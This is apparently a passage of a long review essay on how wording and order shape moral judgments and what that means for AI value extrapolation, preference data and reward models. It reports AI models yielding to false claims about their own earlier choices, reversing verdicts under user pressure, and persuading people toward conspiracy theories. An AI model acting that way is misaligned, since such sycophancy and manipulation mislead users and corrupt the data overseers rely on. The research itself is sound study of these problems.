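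Three of the seven problems were moral ones, the disease problem and two about fairness. The others included gambles, a lost theater ticket and a choice between cancer treatments. In one of the fairness problems, students considered a tax difference between families with more and fewer children, and said whether it should be larger for the poor or for the rich. Students tended to want it to be larger for the poor when it was described as a benefit for having more children, but nearly all of them wanted it to be smaller for the poor when it was described as a surcharge for having fewer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average answer was 0.45 with the first description and −0.90 with the second.

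Wording changed the answers to all seven problems, and neither giving reasons nor enjoying thinking reliably reduced the effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 interactions among these factors and found one that was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. In that case, wording affected the choice of cancer treatment only among students who had to justify their answers, the opposite of what we would expect if giving reasons reduced the effect.

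The test was less sensitive for any one problem. In the disease problem, 28 percent chose the gamble under one wording and 68 percent under the other. With 234 students divided among the four combinations of wording and instructions, a change in that 40-point gap has a margin of error of about plus or minus 23 points, so giving reasons could have halved the effect without the researchers noticing. The combined results are more convincing. Students' need for cognition had almost no correlation (0.02) with how often their answers across the problems matched the wording they saw. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* also notes that research on thinking styles has tended to find small effects.

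Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of making people reflect, in five experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, some expected double pay for a correct answer, some knew they would have to explain their answer in detail, and some solved a math puzzle first to put them in an analytical frame of mind. A control group just read the case and answered.

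Kneer and colleagues wanted to see whether reflection moved ordinary people toward philosophers' answers, so they chose cases on which philosophers largely agree. The cases were about knowledge and reference, not right and wrong. In one, Wanda reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be correct, and participants said whether she knows what time it is. Most philosophers say she doesn't. The other cases concerned whether a student can know a date without believing it, whether people attribute knowledge differently when a side effect is bad, and whom a name refers to.

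Kneer and colleagues count only two of 18 comparisons with a control group in which reflection made a difference, and in both it moved people away from the philosophers' view. Even those two are doubtful, because they come from a repeat of the clock experiment, whose first run had seemed to point in the opposite direction, and only the effect of extra pay was significant on its own (p = 0.004, compared with 0.15 for giving reasons). People who chose to take longer, or who preferred analytical thinking, also answered much like everyone else.

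This is good evidence that brief reflection rarely changes verdicts on these cases, but the experiments were not designed to measure whether it reduces framing or order effects. On that question, Kneer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who enjoyed thinking, or did well on tricky math puzzles, were no less sensitive than others to irrelevant influences such as font or presentation order.

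People who reflect may mostly look for reasons to support the judgment they have already made. Reflection helps with a math puzzle because a person who checks her answer can see that it is wrong by her own standards. Someone who has read only one version of the disease problem has no such error to find. Her answer and her reasons for it both seem reasonable. The choice blindness experiments fit this explanation, since participants found reasons even for answers they had never given.

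Asking people to restate the problem may reduce framing effects more than asking them to defend an answer. In an experiment with 257 people, some had to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. No framing effect was found among those who did this and also enjoyed thinking. In a related experiment with 206 people, asking for reasons showed no benefit. The result for restating applies only to a subgroup and could be a fluke, but it makes sense that putting a problem into new words would weaken the influence of the original wording.

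### Seeing both versions

People who see both wordings can notice that they are about to contradict themselves. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 other students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and new names for the programs. Seventy-two percent chose the same program both times. The figure was 79 percent among students who enjoyed thinking and 65 percent among the others.

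The more thoughtful students were better at sticking to their first answer, but wording influenced both groups' first answers equally. Overall, 25 percent of students chose the gamble if their first version mentioned lives saved, and 57 percent if it mentioned deaths. The more thoughtful students' consistency therefore doesn't show that reflection reduced the effect of wording.

If every student had recognized the second version and repeated her first choice, nobody would have contradicted herself, but the 32-point gap between those who started with "saved" and those who started with "die" would remain. The framing effect would have become an order effect. Something similar can happen even when both versions are on the same page. In a study of risky choices, people who read the version about gains first were more likely to choose the certain option in both, and the researchers concluded that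 people anchored on whichever version they read first.

For reflection to reduce the effects, people also have to realize that the versions describe the same problem. When other researchers presented the versions a week apart, students who enjoyed thinking were no more consistent than other students.

The students who switched help answer a question from the previous section about how many people move against the general trend. In the disease problem, a quarter of those who changed their answer chose the gamble when the question mentioned lives saved and the certain option when it mentioned deaths. About 21 percent of all the students therefore switched in the expected direction and 7 percent in the other. The net change of 14 points is half of the 28 percent who gave different answers, although some of them might have changed their minds even if the wording had stayed the same.

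Comparing versions is most useful when the two descriptions clearly mean the same thing, because then a person who answers them differently has a reason to revise. Even so, in the 2026 experiment with 1,313 people, many inconsistencies remained after people had a chance to reconsider. By contrast, a person can reasonably judge Switch and Push differently, so she can't tell from seeing both whether her verdicts are mistaken. Comparing two different acts can also create new reversals, as it did for direct and indirect killing.

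### Arguments and other people

Someone who reflects alone may only find more reasons for what she already thinks, whereas another person's argument can give her a reason against it. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested whether people need time to benefit from such an argument. Participants read about consensual sex between adult siblings, along with a strong or weak argument that this was not wrong. In this sample of 142 people, the argument's strength affected their judgments only if they had extra time to think about it.

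That result has not held up, though it would have been encouraging for the reflection defence because it suggests that time helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. A 2022 paper with the same title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, describes two preregistered attempts to replicate it with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. In the first attempt, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made any difference. In the second, with 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had time to reflect.

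Paxton and colleagues also found that people made more utilitarian judgments, which favor the best overall outcome, after solving math puzzles with tempting wrong answers. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the team's findings. In one of them, the puzzles did not make later judgments more utilitarian.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that arguments do sometimes change people's moral views. They cite research in which participants met a compelling objection to a belief they held, or realized that a verdict conflicted with a principle they accepted. To test whether arguments also reduce order effects, a researcher would have to show groups the cases in different orders, give every group the same arguments, and then check whether the groups' verdicts had moved closer together. The experiments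 by Paxton's team and the Czech replications kept the case the same, so they can't answer this question.

Discussion might also reveal an order effect that people would miss when thinking alone. But if everyone in the group read the cases in the same order, like philosophers who all learned Switch before Loop, nothing would alert them to the effect.

### Minutes and months

Kneer and colleagues tested what they call thin reflection, which means giving a question attention, effort and time. A defender of reflection can reply that philosophers mean more than this. Antti Kauppinen argued in 2007 that to find out what people really think, a philosopher has to talk with them, vary the examples, draw out the implications and clear up misreadings, which he thought no questionnaire could do.

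Kneer and colleagues give two main answers. First, they rightly say that nobody should win the argument by defining reflection as whatever is free of bias. Defenders still need evidence that thicker reflection makes judgments less dependent on irrelevant things. Second, they say that philosophers don't usually reflect in Kauppinen's way when they judge a case, but judge it first and compare it with other cases afterward. This is less persuasive, because a philosopher can revise her first verdict after the comparison, and reflective equilibrium consists largely of such revisions.

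According to a summary on Daily Nous, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that much of the research behind skepticism about reflection concerns people analyzing their reasons, which she considers fairly unimportant for making good decisions. She defends a different activity, in which people fit their values and needs together into a coherent whole. Writing a rationale for one questionnaire answer is a poor test of that activity.

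A philosopher may also work on a problem for years, whereas experimenters have enforced pauses of 15 seconds to two minutes. Sieck and Yates's 50 minutes was exceptional. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong followed people for about two weeks, but each person saw the dilemmas in the same order every time, so the study could not show whether order effects fade.

In a proper test, students would be randomly assigned to start a course with either Switch or Push, study the same cases and arguments over several months, and give their verdicts at the end. If the two groups still disagreed, more reflection of the same kind would be unlikely to help. Agreement would show that extended reflection had removed the effect of the starting case, as its defenders expect, but both groups could still have been influenced in the same way by the teacher and by the wording and order of the rest of the material.

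## How much could an extrapolating system's choices change its conclusions?

Nobody has followed people through months of guided reflection to find out whether those who start with Switch and those who start with Push end up agreeing. An extrapolating system would have to predict the outcome of such reflection for a great many people. The best-known plan for such a system is coherent extrapolated volition, the 2004 proposal that introduced Fred and his two boxes. Under this plan, a superintelligent AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

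Yudkowsky suggests that the system would model each person's mind and estimate the effect of certain upgrades, such as giving her new knowledge, having her think for a year, or letting her grow up for another fifty. The modeled people would also influence each other, since real people don't form their moral views alone. He uses three terms for what can go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 percent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his extrapolated wish has spread.
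- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's wish is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is today. At a short distance he would readily agree with it, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

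When spread and muddle are too high, the system must leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. It also weighs preferences by strength and clarity instead of just counting votes, so a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent.

An order effect ought to show up as spread. If Fred would approve of flipping the switch after one sequence of cases and condemn it after another, nobody can predict his verdict without knowing the sequence. But the system will detect this only if it tries both sequences. If it always started with Switch, it would get the same answer every time and could report it with great confidence. Yudkowsky's list of the causes of spread includes chance events, unknown facts and calculations too hard to finish, but not the way the system presents a question.

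### What somebody has to settle

A designer can't leave the procedure vague. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article that the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky argues that telling a chess program to make wise, well-informed moves is useless until someone has defined winning in a way that a computer can check. "What Fred would conclude after ideal reflection" also needs such a definition, so the designer or the system must settle at least six things.

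| Choice | One defensible option | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Starting judgments | What Fred thinks today | What he thinks on average over a month |
| Wording | The bystander saves five people | The bystander kills one person |
| Order of cases and arguments | Switch before Push | Push before Switch |
| Stopping point | A simulated year | Fifty simulated years |
| Aggregation rule | A majority decides | Strong opinions count for more |
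| Test of endorsement | Fred approves of the result today | Fred approves of it once he has finished reflecting |

The first row matters because participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study reversed about one in seven of their answers to sacrificial dilemmas within a week. A system that took its snapshot of Fred in a different week would sometimes start from a different verdict.

An extrapolating system could present ten cases in 3,628,800 different orders. If each case also has two acceptable wordings, there are about 3.7 billion ways to present them. The choice of stopping point and aggregation rule adds more options.

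Yudkowsky raises a related worry, that programmers might keep trying acceptable designs until one gave results they liked, which he would call gerrymandering. He would allow them about three tries. He equates this to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because picking one of three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 yes-or-no decisions. Sixteen tries, or four bits, would be far too many. By the same count, freely choosing the order of ten cases amounts to 21.8 bits.

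That figure is probably a very loose upper limit on influence. Many of the orders would lead to the same conclusions, and on a single yes-or-no question the choice of order can have at most one bit of influence. Still, it makes little sense to limit how many tries the programmers get if each design leaves the system free to pick among millions of sequences.

The proposal includes a clause saying that the system should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. But what they would wish may also depend on how the system asks them and what it shows them first. Yudkowsky accepts that the process has to start somewhere. He writes that different starting definitions might all lead to the same endpoint, or they might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He could accept different endpoints as long as life would be good in all of them.

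The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined theories of this kind in 2021, is more worried about this. A procedure that changes someone's values will often leave her with values that approve of the procedure. If the only requirement is that she endorses the procedure afterward, a wide range of procedures will pass, including some we would call brainwashing.

### Measuring leverage

A system's leverage on a question is the range of conclusions it could reach by switching between equally defensible procedures while the person and the facts stay the same. Two procedures are equally defensible if they convey the same information and arguments, and nobody can justify preferring one without appealing to the verdict it produces. This excludes procedures that lie to Fred or drug him, which could produce almost any conclusion.

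People can disagree about which procedures qualify. A teacher might argue that simple cases should come before complicated ones, and if she is right, starting with Loop is worse than starting with Switch. It is harder to argue for either order of Switch and Drop, which are about equally simple.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, people judged diverting a trolley onto someone (Switch) and dropping him in front of it (Drop). The share who rated the two acts alike was 46 percent when Switch came first and 70 percent when Drop came first. If a system used these judgments to find out whether humanity sees a moral difference between the acts, its choice of order could change the share who see none by 24 percentage points. If it went by the majority, it would conclude that humanity sees a difference when Switch came first, but not when Drop did.

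The table applies three voting rules to this comparison and to two other results from earlier sections. If neither side reaches the threshold, the system gives no answer.

| Question | Share saying yes, Switch first | Share saying yes, Switch second | Majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are Drop and Switch morally alike? | 46% | 70% | No, then yes | No answer, then yes | No answer in either order |
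| Are Push and Switch morally alike? | 24% | 45% | No in both orders | No, then no answer | No, then no answer |
| Is it acceptable to flip the switch? (Lanteri and colleagues) | 94% | 78% | Yes in both orders | Yes in both orders | Yes in both orders |

The shift in the second row is almost as large as in the first, but it doesn't change the majority view, because most people distinguish Push from Switch in either order. In the third row, opinion is so lopsided that a 16-point shift doesn't change the result under any of the rules. So even when two questions are equally sensitive to order, a system's choice of order can completely determine the answer to one and have no effect on the other. The system has the most control where opinion is closely divided, which is presumably where people would most want its help.

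A stricter voting rule prevents the worst result, where the system's choices could lead it to report opposite conclusions. But those choices can still determine whether it reports a consensus or none. Under the two-thirds rule, this is true even for Push and Switch, where a simple majority gave a stable answer.

Mixing the orders works better in this example. Suppose that a share w of the simulated people start with Drop and the rest with Switch. The share who see no difference is then 46 + 24w percent, which is above 50 percent when w is above one-sixth and reaches 58 percent with an even mixture. To report that Drop and Switch are different, the system would have to start more than five-sixths of people with Switch, which would be hard to defend. So requiring a balanced mixture can remove most of the system's ability to change its conclusion by choosing the order of two cases.

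The result for a whole population can also be steadier than the results for its members. By the earlier bounds, between 24 and 84 percent of people would have compared Drop and Switch differently in the other order. An even mixture of the two orders gives a stable total, but a system meant to treat each person according to her own values would still have no stable answer for at least 24 percent of them.

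People gave all of these answers after a minute or two of thought, not after ideal reflection. The answers show how leverage works and how to measure it, but an extrapolating system's actual leverage could be much smaller or larger.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone proposed building such a system. According to one popular theory, what is good for a person is what she would want, or would advise herself to want, if she were fully informed and perfectly rational. Richard Brandt held in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and ideally vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can affect a person differently when presented in different media, such as words or pictures, so the theory gives no single result until someone chooses the medium. Connie Rosati raised a similar objection about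 the order in which a person takes in the information. She also doubted that any one person could adopt all the points of view she would need to appreciate every life open to her.

In 1994, David Sobel raised objections that crazy88 and a co-author apply to extrapolated volition. One is that an idealized person's outlook changes over time, which produces a series of advisors who may disagree, rather than a single advisor. Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can bias a person's judgment of the next. He considered a remedy in which the advisor lives each life, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

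The amnesia serves the same purpose as a between-subjects design, because each life gets a judge who hasn't seen the others. It also has the same problem, because somebody eventually has to combine the separate judgments. Sobel points out that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. The advisor with all the memories may judge each life by standards she didn't have when she lived it. Sobel also suggests that the process might drive her insane.

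crazy88 and the co-author think that a parliament could avoid most of this. The system would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. This at least keeps the disagreement in view. But someone has to choose who gets a seat, and if most of the possible paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a parliament of the mad.

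They also distinguish extrapolation from ideal advisor theories, which define what is good for someone and so have to give a clear answer in every case. Extrapolation is only a way of finding out what is good for her, and can be useful without being perfect. If they are right, an order effect is a kind of measurement error, and averaging over many orders is a sensible way to reduce it. But this defense works only if what is good for someone doesn't depend on the result of the extrapolation. If Fred's values just are whatever he would conclude after reflection, neither order's result is more accurate than the other, and the choice of order partly decides what his values are.

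Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches a related conclusion about Peter Railton's version of the theory, on which a thing is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. My informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that it would be irrational for me to acquire, and we can't tell whether it would be irrational without specifying how I would acquire it. My informed self's recommendations are therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to me. On this view, the route from Fred's present opinions to the recommended ones is part of what makes the recommendation reasonable, so a system has to consider that route when deciding what to recommend.

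### How much does approval prove?

A moral survey by Hall and colleagues suggests that asking people whether they accept a conclusion is a weak safeguard. The researchers reversed some of the participants' answers and presented them as the originals, and participants accepted about 53 percent of the reversed answers.

A person's approval can be weak evidence that a system has predicted their values correctly. Suppose that a system makes 200 predictions about Fred's values and gets half of them exactly backward. Fred approves of 95 of the 100 correct ones. If he accepts reversed predictions as often as people in the survey accepted reversed answers, he also approves of 53 of the 100 wrong ones. Only 64 percent of the predictions he approved would then be correct (95 of 148), compared with 50 percent of all 200. For opinions at the ends of the scale, where people missed 31 percent of reversals,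 the figure would be about 75 percent.

His objections are much more informative, because he rejects 47 wrong predictions and only 5 correct ones, so 90 percent of what he rejects is wrong. A designer should therefore give more weight to a person's objections than to her approval. Yudkowsky recommends something similar for other reasons, and discusses appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and let the system proceed or stop it.

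The survey is an imperfect guide to how Fred would react. Its participants had good reason to accept the answers they were shown, because they believed they had written them by hand a few minutes earlier. Fred might be more suspicious of a machine's claim about what he would think in fifty years, or he might defer to the machine more if he believed it understood him better than he understood himself.

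Fred's approval is a worse test of a prediction when the predicted values are further from his current ones. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether to abolish slavery at all if it led to that. If moral growth makes correct conclusions look repellent, Fred might approve of only 40 of the 100 correct predictions while still accepting 53 of the wrong ones. His approval would then be slight evidence that a prediction was wrong.

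Asking the Fred who has finished reflecting avoids that problem but creates another. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it beforehand may regard its effect as brainwashing, but after reading it he would say it had opened his eyes. He endorses his own position both before and after, so we can't use his endorsement to decide whether reading the novel should count as part of ideal reflection.

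People's opinion of the process isn't a reliable check either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it persuaded people in both directions. Participants it steered toward the theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the others did. The researchers could tell which group had been misled because the beliefs were about facts, but there may be no such independent check for moral beliefs.

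Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections could reverse the effect. This suggests a better test than simple approval. The system could show Fred both conclusions, tell him which order of cases led to each, and ask whether he has a reason to prefer one. If he doesn't, the system should conclude that he has no settled view yet. The side-by-side presentation could also influence him, but he would know what the system had varied.

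### Would the paths converge?

A defender of extrapolation can say that all this evidence comes from people who have barely begun to reflect. After fifty simulated years, Ana, who started with Push, and Ben, who started with Switch, will both have thought about thousands of cases, and it would be surprising if the first case still decided their views of the trolley problem. They can also learn about order effects, reread the cases in other orders and argue with each other. Minds Almost Meeting's *Evidence order bias* gives the usual norm for rational belief, which is that people's beliefs should depend on all the evidence they have, not on the order in which they got it. If ideal reflection brings people closer to this norm, the effect of order should shrink toward zero.

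The experiments don't refute this, since hardly any gave people more than a couple of minutes to reflect, but they make it unsafe to assume. Philosophers who had studied the trolley problem for years were still influenced by the order of cases, although published criticism may correct the order effects that a questionnaire detects. Early verdicts can also affect later ones, if Ana and Ben each adopt a principle to explain their first verdict and then use it to interpret the next thousand cases.

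Agreement between the paths also wouldn't prove that their conclusion was right. Carlsmith raises the possibility that every version of a person, whatever path she takes, comes to accept the same seductive but mistaken idea. A more ordinary problem is more likely. All the paths that a designer tries will share the choices she didn't think to vary, and those shared choices may be why the paths agree.

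The defender has a stronger case for judgments that hardly change. When Dabbagh asked the question clearly, at least 93 percent of people agreed, in either order, that saving the five counts in favor of flipping the switch. Carlsmith, despite his doubts, is confident that no one he might plausibly become would devote himself to torturing cats. A system could limit itself to conclusions like these. The experiments support this reply more directly than any other because they can identify which judgments stay the same when wording and order change.

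The drawback is that the system would give little guidance on the hard questions, and giving none isn't always neutral. In Switch, a system that takes no action because people's extrapolated verdicts conflict lets the trolley kill five people, which is what one side of the dispute recommends.

Another reply is that path dependence is not a problem. Someone who grew up in Lisbon may love the city, know that she would have loved Oslo if she had grown up there, and see no reason to love Lisbon less. If people partly create their own values, she might have several possible futures, each with different values and each fully her own. On this view, as long as she would endorse every step, it doesn't matter that other steps would have led to different values.

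This reply is persuasive for attachments and ways of life, but much less so for whether one person may kill another to save five, where the two endpoints contradict each other and the victim has an interest in which one results. It also overlooks a difference between living a life and having a system choose one. Nobody picked Lisbon in order to produce a person who loves it, but an extrapolating system could foresee where each path leads before choosing one, and a person who endorsed every step might still object to that. Finally, the reply relies on endorsement at every step, and in choice blindness experiments people sometimes endorse the opposite of what they said a few minutes before.

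The best reply is that a system can try many paths and report where they disagree. Yudkowsky already wants the system to work out its predictions in different ways and keep people's options open where the results diverge. His *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as superposing all the reflective equilibria humanity might reach and looking for what has the most coherent support among them. The parliament of possible selves is another way to do this.

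A system could feasibly check whether the order of cases changes Fred's conclusion by trying a random sample of orders. Suppose 10 percent of the 3,628,800 orders of ten cases lead Fred to a different conclusion. A system that tries 30 orders at random will miss all of these only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If only 1 percent of the orders make a difference, 300 random tries will find at least one about 95 percent of the time. An outside auditor could run the same check without knowing how the system had chosen its order.

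Random sampling, though, covers only the features that somebody has thought to vary. Shuffling the usual trolley cases would not have revealed that adding irrelevant options makes ethicists more willing to push the man off the bridge. The experiments can show designers which features of a presentation to vary. Someone must also decide what happens when the paths disagree and how to describe the disagreement, since the same result could be reported as "most of your possible selves approve" or "four in ten of your possible selves condemn this."

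### Predicting reflection and guiding it

Everything so far applies to a system that simulates Fred's reflection without speaking to him or changing his actual opinions. Better simulation wouldn't reduce the system's influence over the conclusions. Even if it predicted perfectly what he'd conclude in each order, it would still have to decide which order counts.

A system could instead guide real people through the cases and arguments, with the advantage that they can object, ask for a different example or walk away. But the system would then be changing the opinions it was supposed to discover. If it predicted that Fred would come to condemn flipping the switch and then led him through a sequence that had this effect, the prediction would come true whether or not it described anything he valued beforehand.

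Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this. He guessed that the system would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for them. Withholding the reasoning protects people from being led, but it also means Fred never learns which order the system used, so he can't complain about it.

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how far a guide could move people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against people in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The models shifted opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In one experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI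 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision about donating. A system that guides people would therefore pick up almost seven times as much of its own influence if it recorded their values right after the conversation as it would if it waited five to ten months.

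Subtle steering seems to change opinions much less than open argument does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The subject may not have come up often, whereas a system that guides moral reflection would have people's full attention.

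These results concern donations and policy, so the percentages don't apply to judgments about killing one person to save five. The AI models were also trying to persuade people to take one side, which an honest guide would not do. But a guide that favors neither side still has to decide how much to tell people about each. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and that people could hardly tell when claims were false. If the amount of information moves people, a guide could influence Fred just by giving him ten true facts for one answer and four for the other.

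## Do AI models and the data they learn from show the same effects?

No extrapolating system exists yet, but researchers already train AI models to predict people's moral choices, and many people ask chatbots for moral advice. Wording and order can affect these models' answers in two ways. First, they can affect the human judgments the models learn from. If everyone who supplied the data had judged Switch before Drop, even a model that learned the data perfectly would predict that most people see a moral difference between the two cases, although most people who judge Drop first see none. Second, a model may answer differently when a user rewords a question, even if the people it learned from would not.

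### Moral choices collected for AI

Researchers who want an AI tool to reflect people's moral views often train a model on choices people make between two options, and they usually ask each person only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) tested whether people choose the same way when asked again. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, given details such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. They made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their details arranged differently. The larger of the paper's two studies analyzed answers from 52 people.

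When almost everyone favored the same patient, individuals were consistent at least 99 percent of the time. In the three controversial comparisons, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time. Someone who makes her usual choice 86 percent of the time will choose differently on two randomly selected occasions about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), whereas people reversed about 14 percent of their answers to sacrificial dilemmas within a week. The layout of the kidney choices changed along with the date, so presentation could have caused some of the instability.

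People took longer over the choices that departed from their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. Choices were least stable when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own standards.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session. Two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed on about 80 percent of all possible comparisons. When the researchers replaced the person with a perfectly consistent rule, agreement was only 89 percent, so about half of the disagreement came from having too little data. The other half suggests that a system would learn somewhat different values from the same person on different days.

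In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five similar sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the choices. Neural networks trained on individual participants' choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after the training data was collected.

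Some participants relied on fewer details in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A system for learning people's values should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow changes that reflect what matters to people, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal which kind occurred. They recommend asking people for their reasons as well. That might help, although choice blindness experiments suggest that people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

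Collecting more data solves only part of the problem. Suppose that 70 percent of people favor a policy and that each answer has a 14 percent chance of reversing at random. The recorded share would be about 64 percent (0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14). Most recorded answers would still favor the policy, and a researcher who knew the error rate could calculate the original 70 percent. But if a questionnaire's wording or question order pushes most people in the same direction, more answers to it would only make the biased figure more precise.

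### Raters who miss a swapped choice

Companies train chatbots partly by showing human raters two answers and asking which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers the way the raters would, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this kind of rating for choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers. In four cases, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected.

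Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had chosen an answer explaining that people associated the planet Venus with the devil. She then defended the other answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

In this non-moral task, the raters had no long-held opinions about the unfamiliar text they were reading, so it is unsurprising that they caught fewer swaps than participants in the moral survey, who corrected 47 percent of swaps. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if participants explicitly mentioned it in their written reasons, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps by the end.

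The experiment suggests that asking raters to review and explain their recorded choices would be a poor way to catch errors. It doesn't show that raters' original choices are unreliable, because the swap came after participants had chosen.

Wu then reversed some of the choices in a large set of ratings to see how this affected reward models. With 10 percent reversed, the models' accuracy in picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16 percent of the choices for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss a substantial problem. Reversing the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest ones. In the kidney studies, people also contradicted themselves most often on close comparisons.

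### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

A company could replace human raters with AI models, so Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen of them. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly and falsely told it that it had preferred the other answer, and asked it to elaborate. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Mistral Large and Small, Qwen 2.5 72B, and two sizes of Qwen3.

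Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time. The other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. The comparison with people is unfair in one respect, because the model's first answer was still in the conversation, whereas the human raters could not look back at theirs.

Wu then asked the models for only a choice in the first round, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. One model improved, and six were almost perfect with or without reasons. The four that got worse could still read their original choice, so they had apparently been relying on the text of their own explanations.

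Open pressure was much more effective than the false statement. When the typical model was correctly told what it had chosen, but also told that the other answer was much better and asked to reconsider, it changed its answer about 91 percent of the time. A designer who wanted one of these models to check its earlier moral verdicts would therefore have to account for users who disagree with those verdicts, as well as errors in the record.

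### Yes-or-no questions

The best-known comparison of moral biases in models and people is *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025). They gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models favored doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. People also have this preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias.

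The researchers also asked about conflicts between self-interest and helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps many people. People chose the helpful option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99 percent of the time when it didn't.

The second bias was toward answering "no". The researchers asked some questions in two forms, so that "yes" to one meant the same as "no" to the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, rewording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Someone asking such a model for advice could get the opposite recommendation by asking whether to stay instead of whether to leave.

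To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version before that training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from training the model to be a good assistant rather than from the text it first learned from, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

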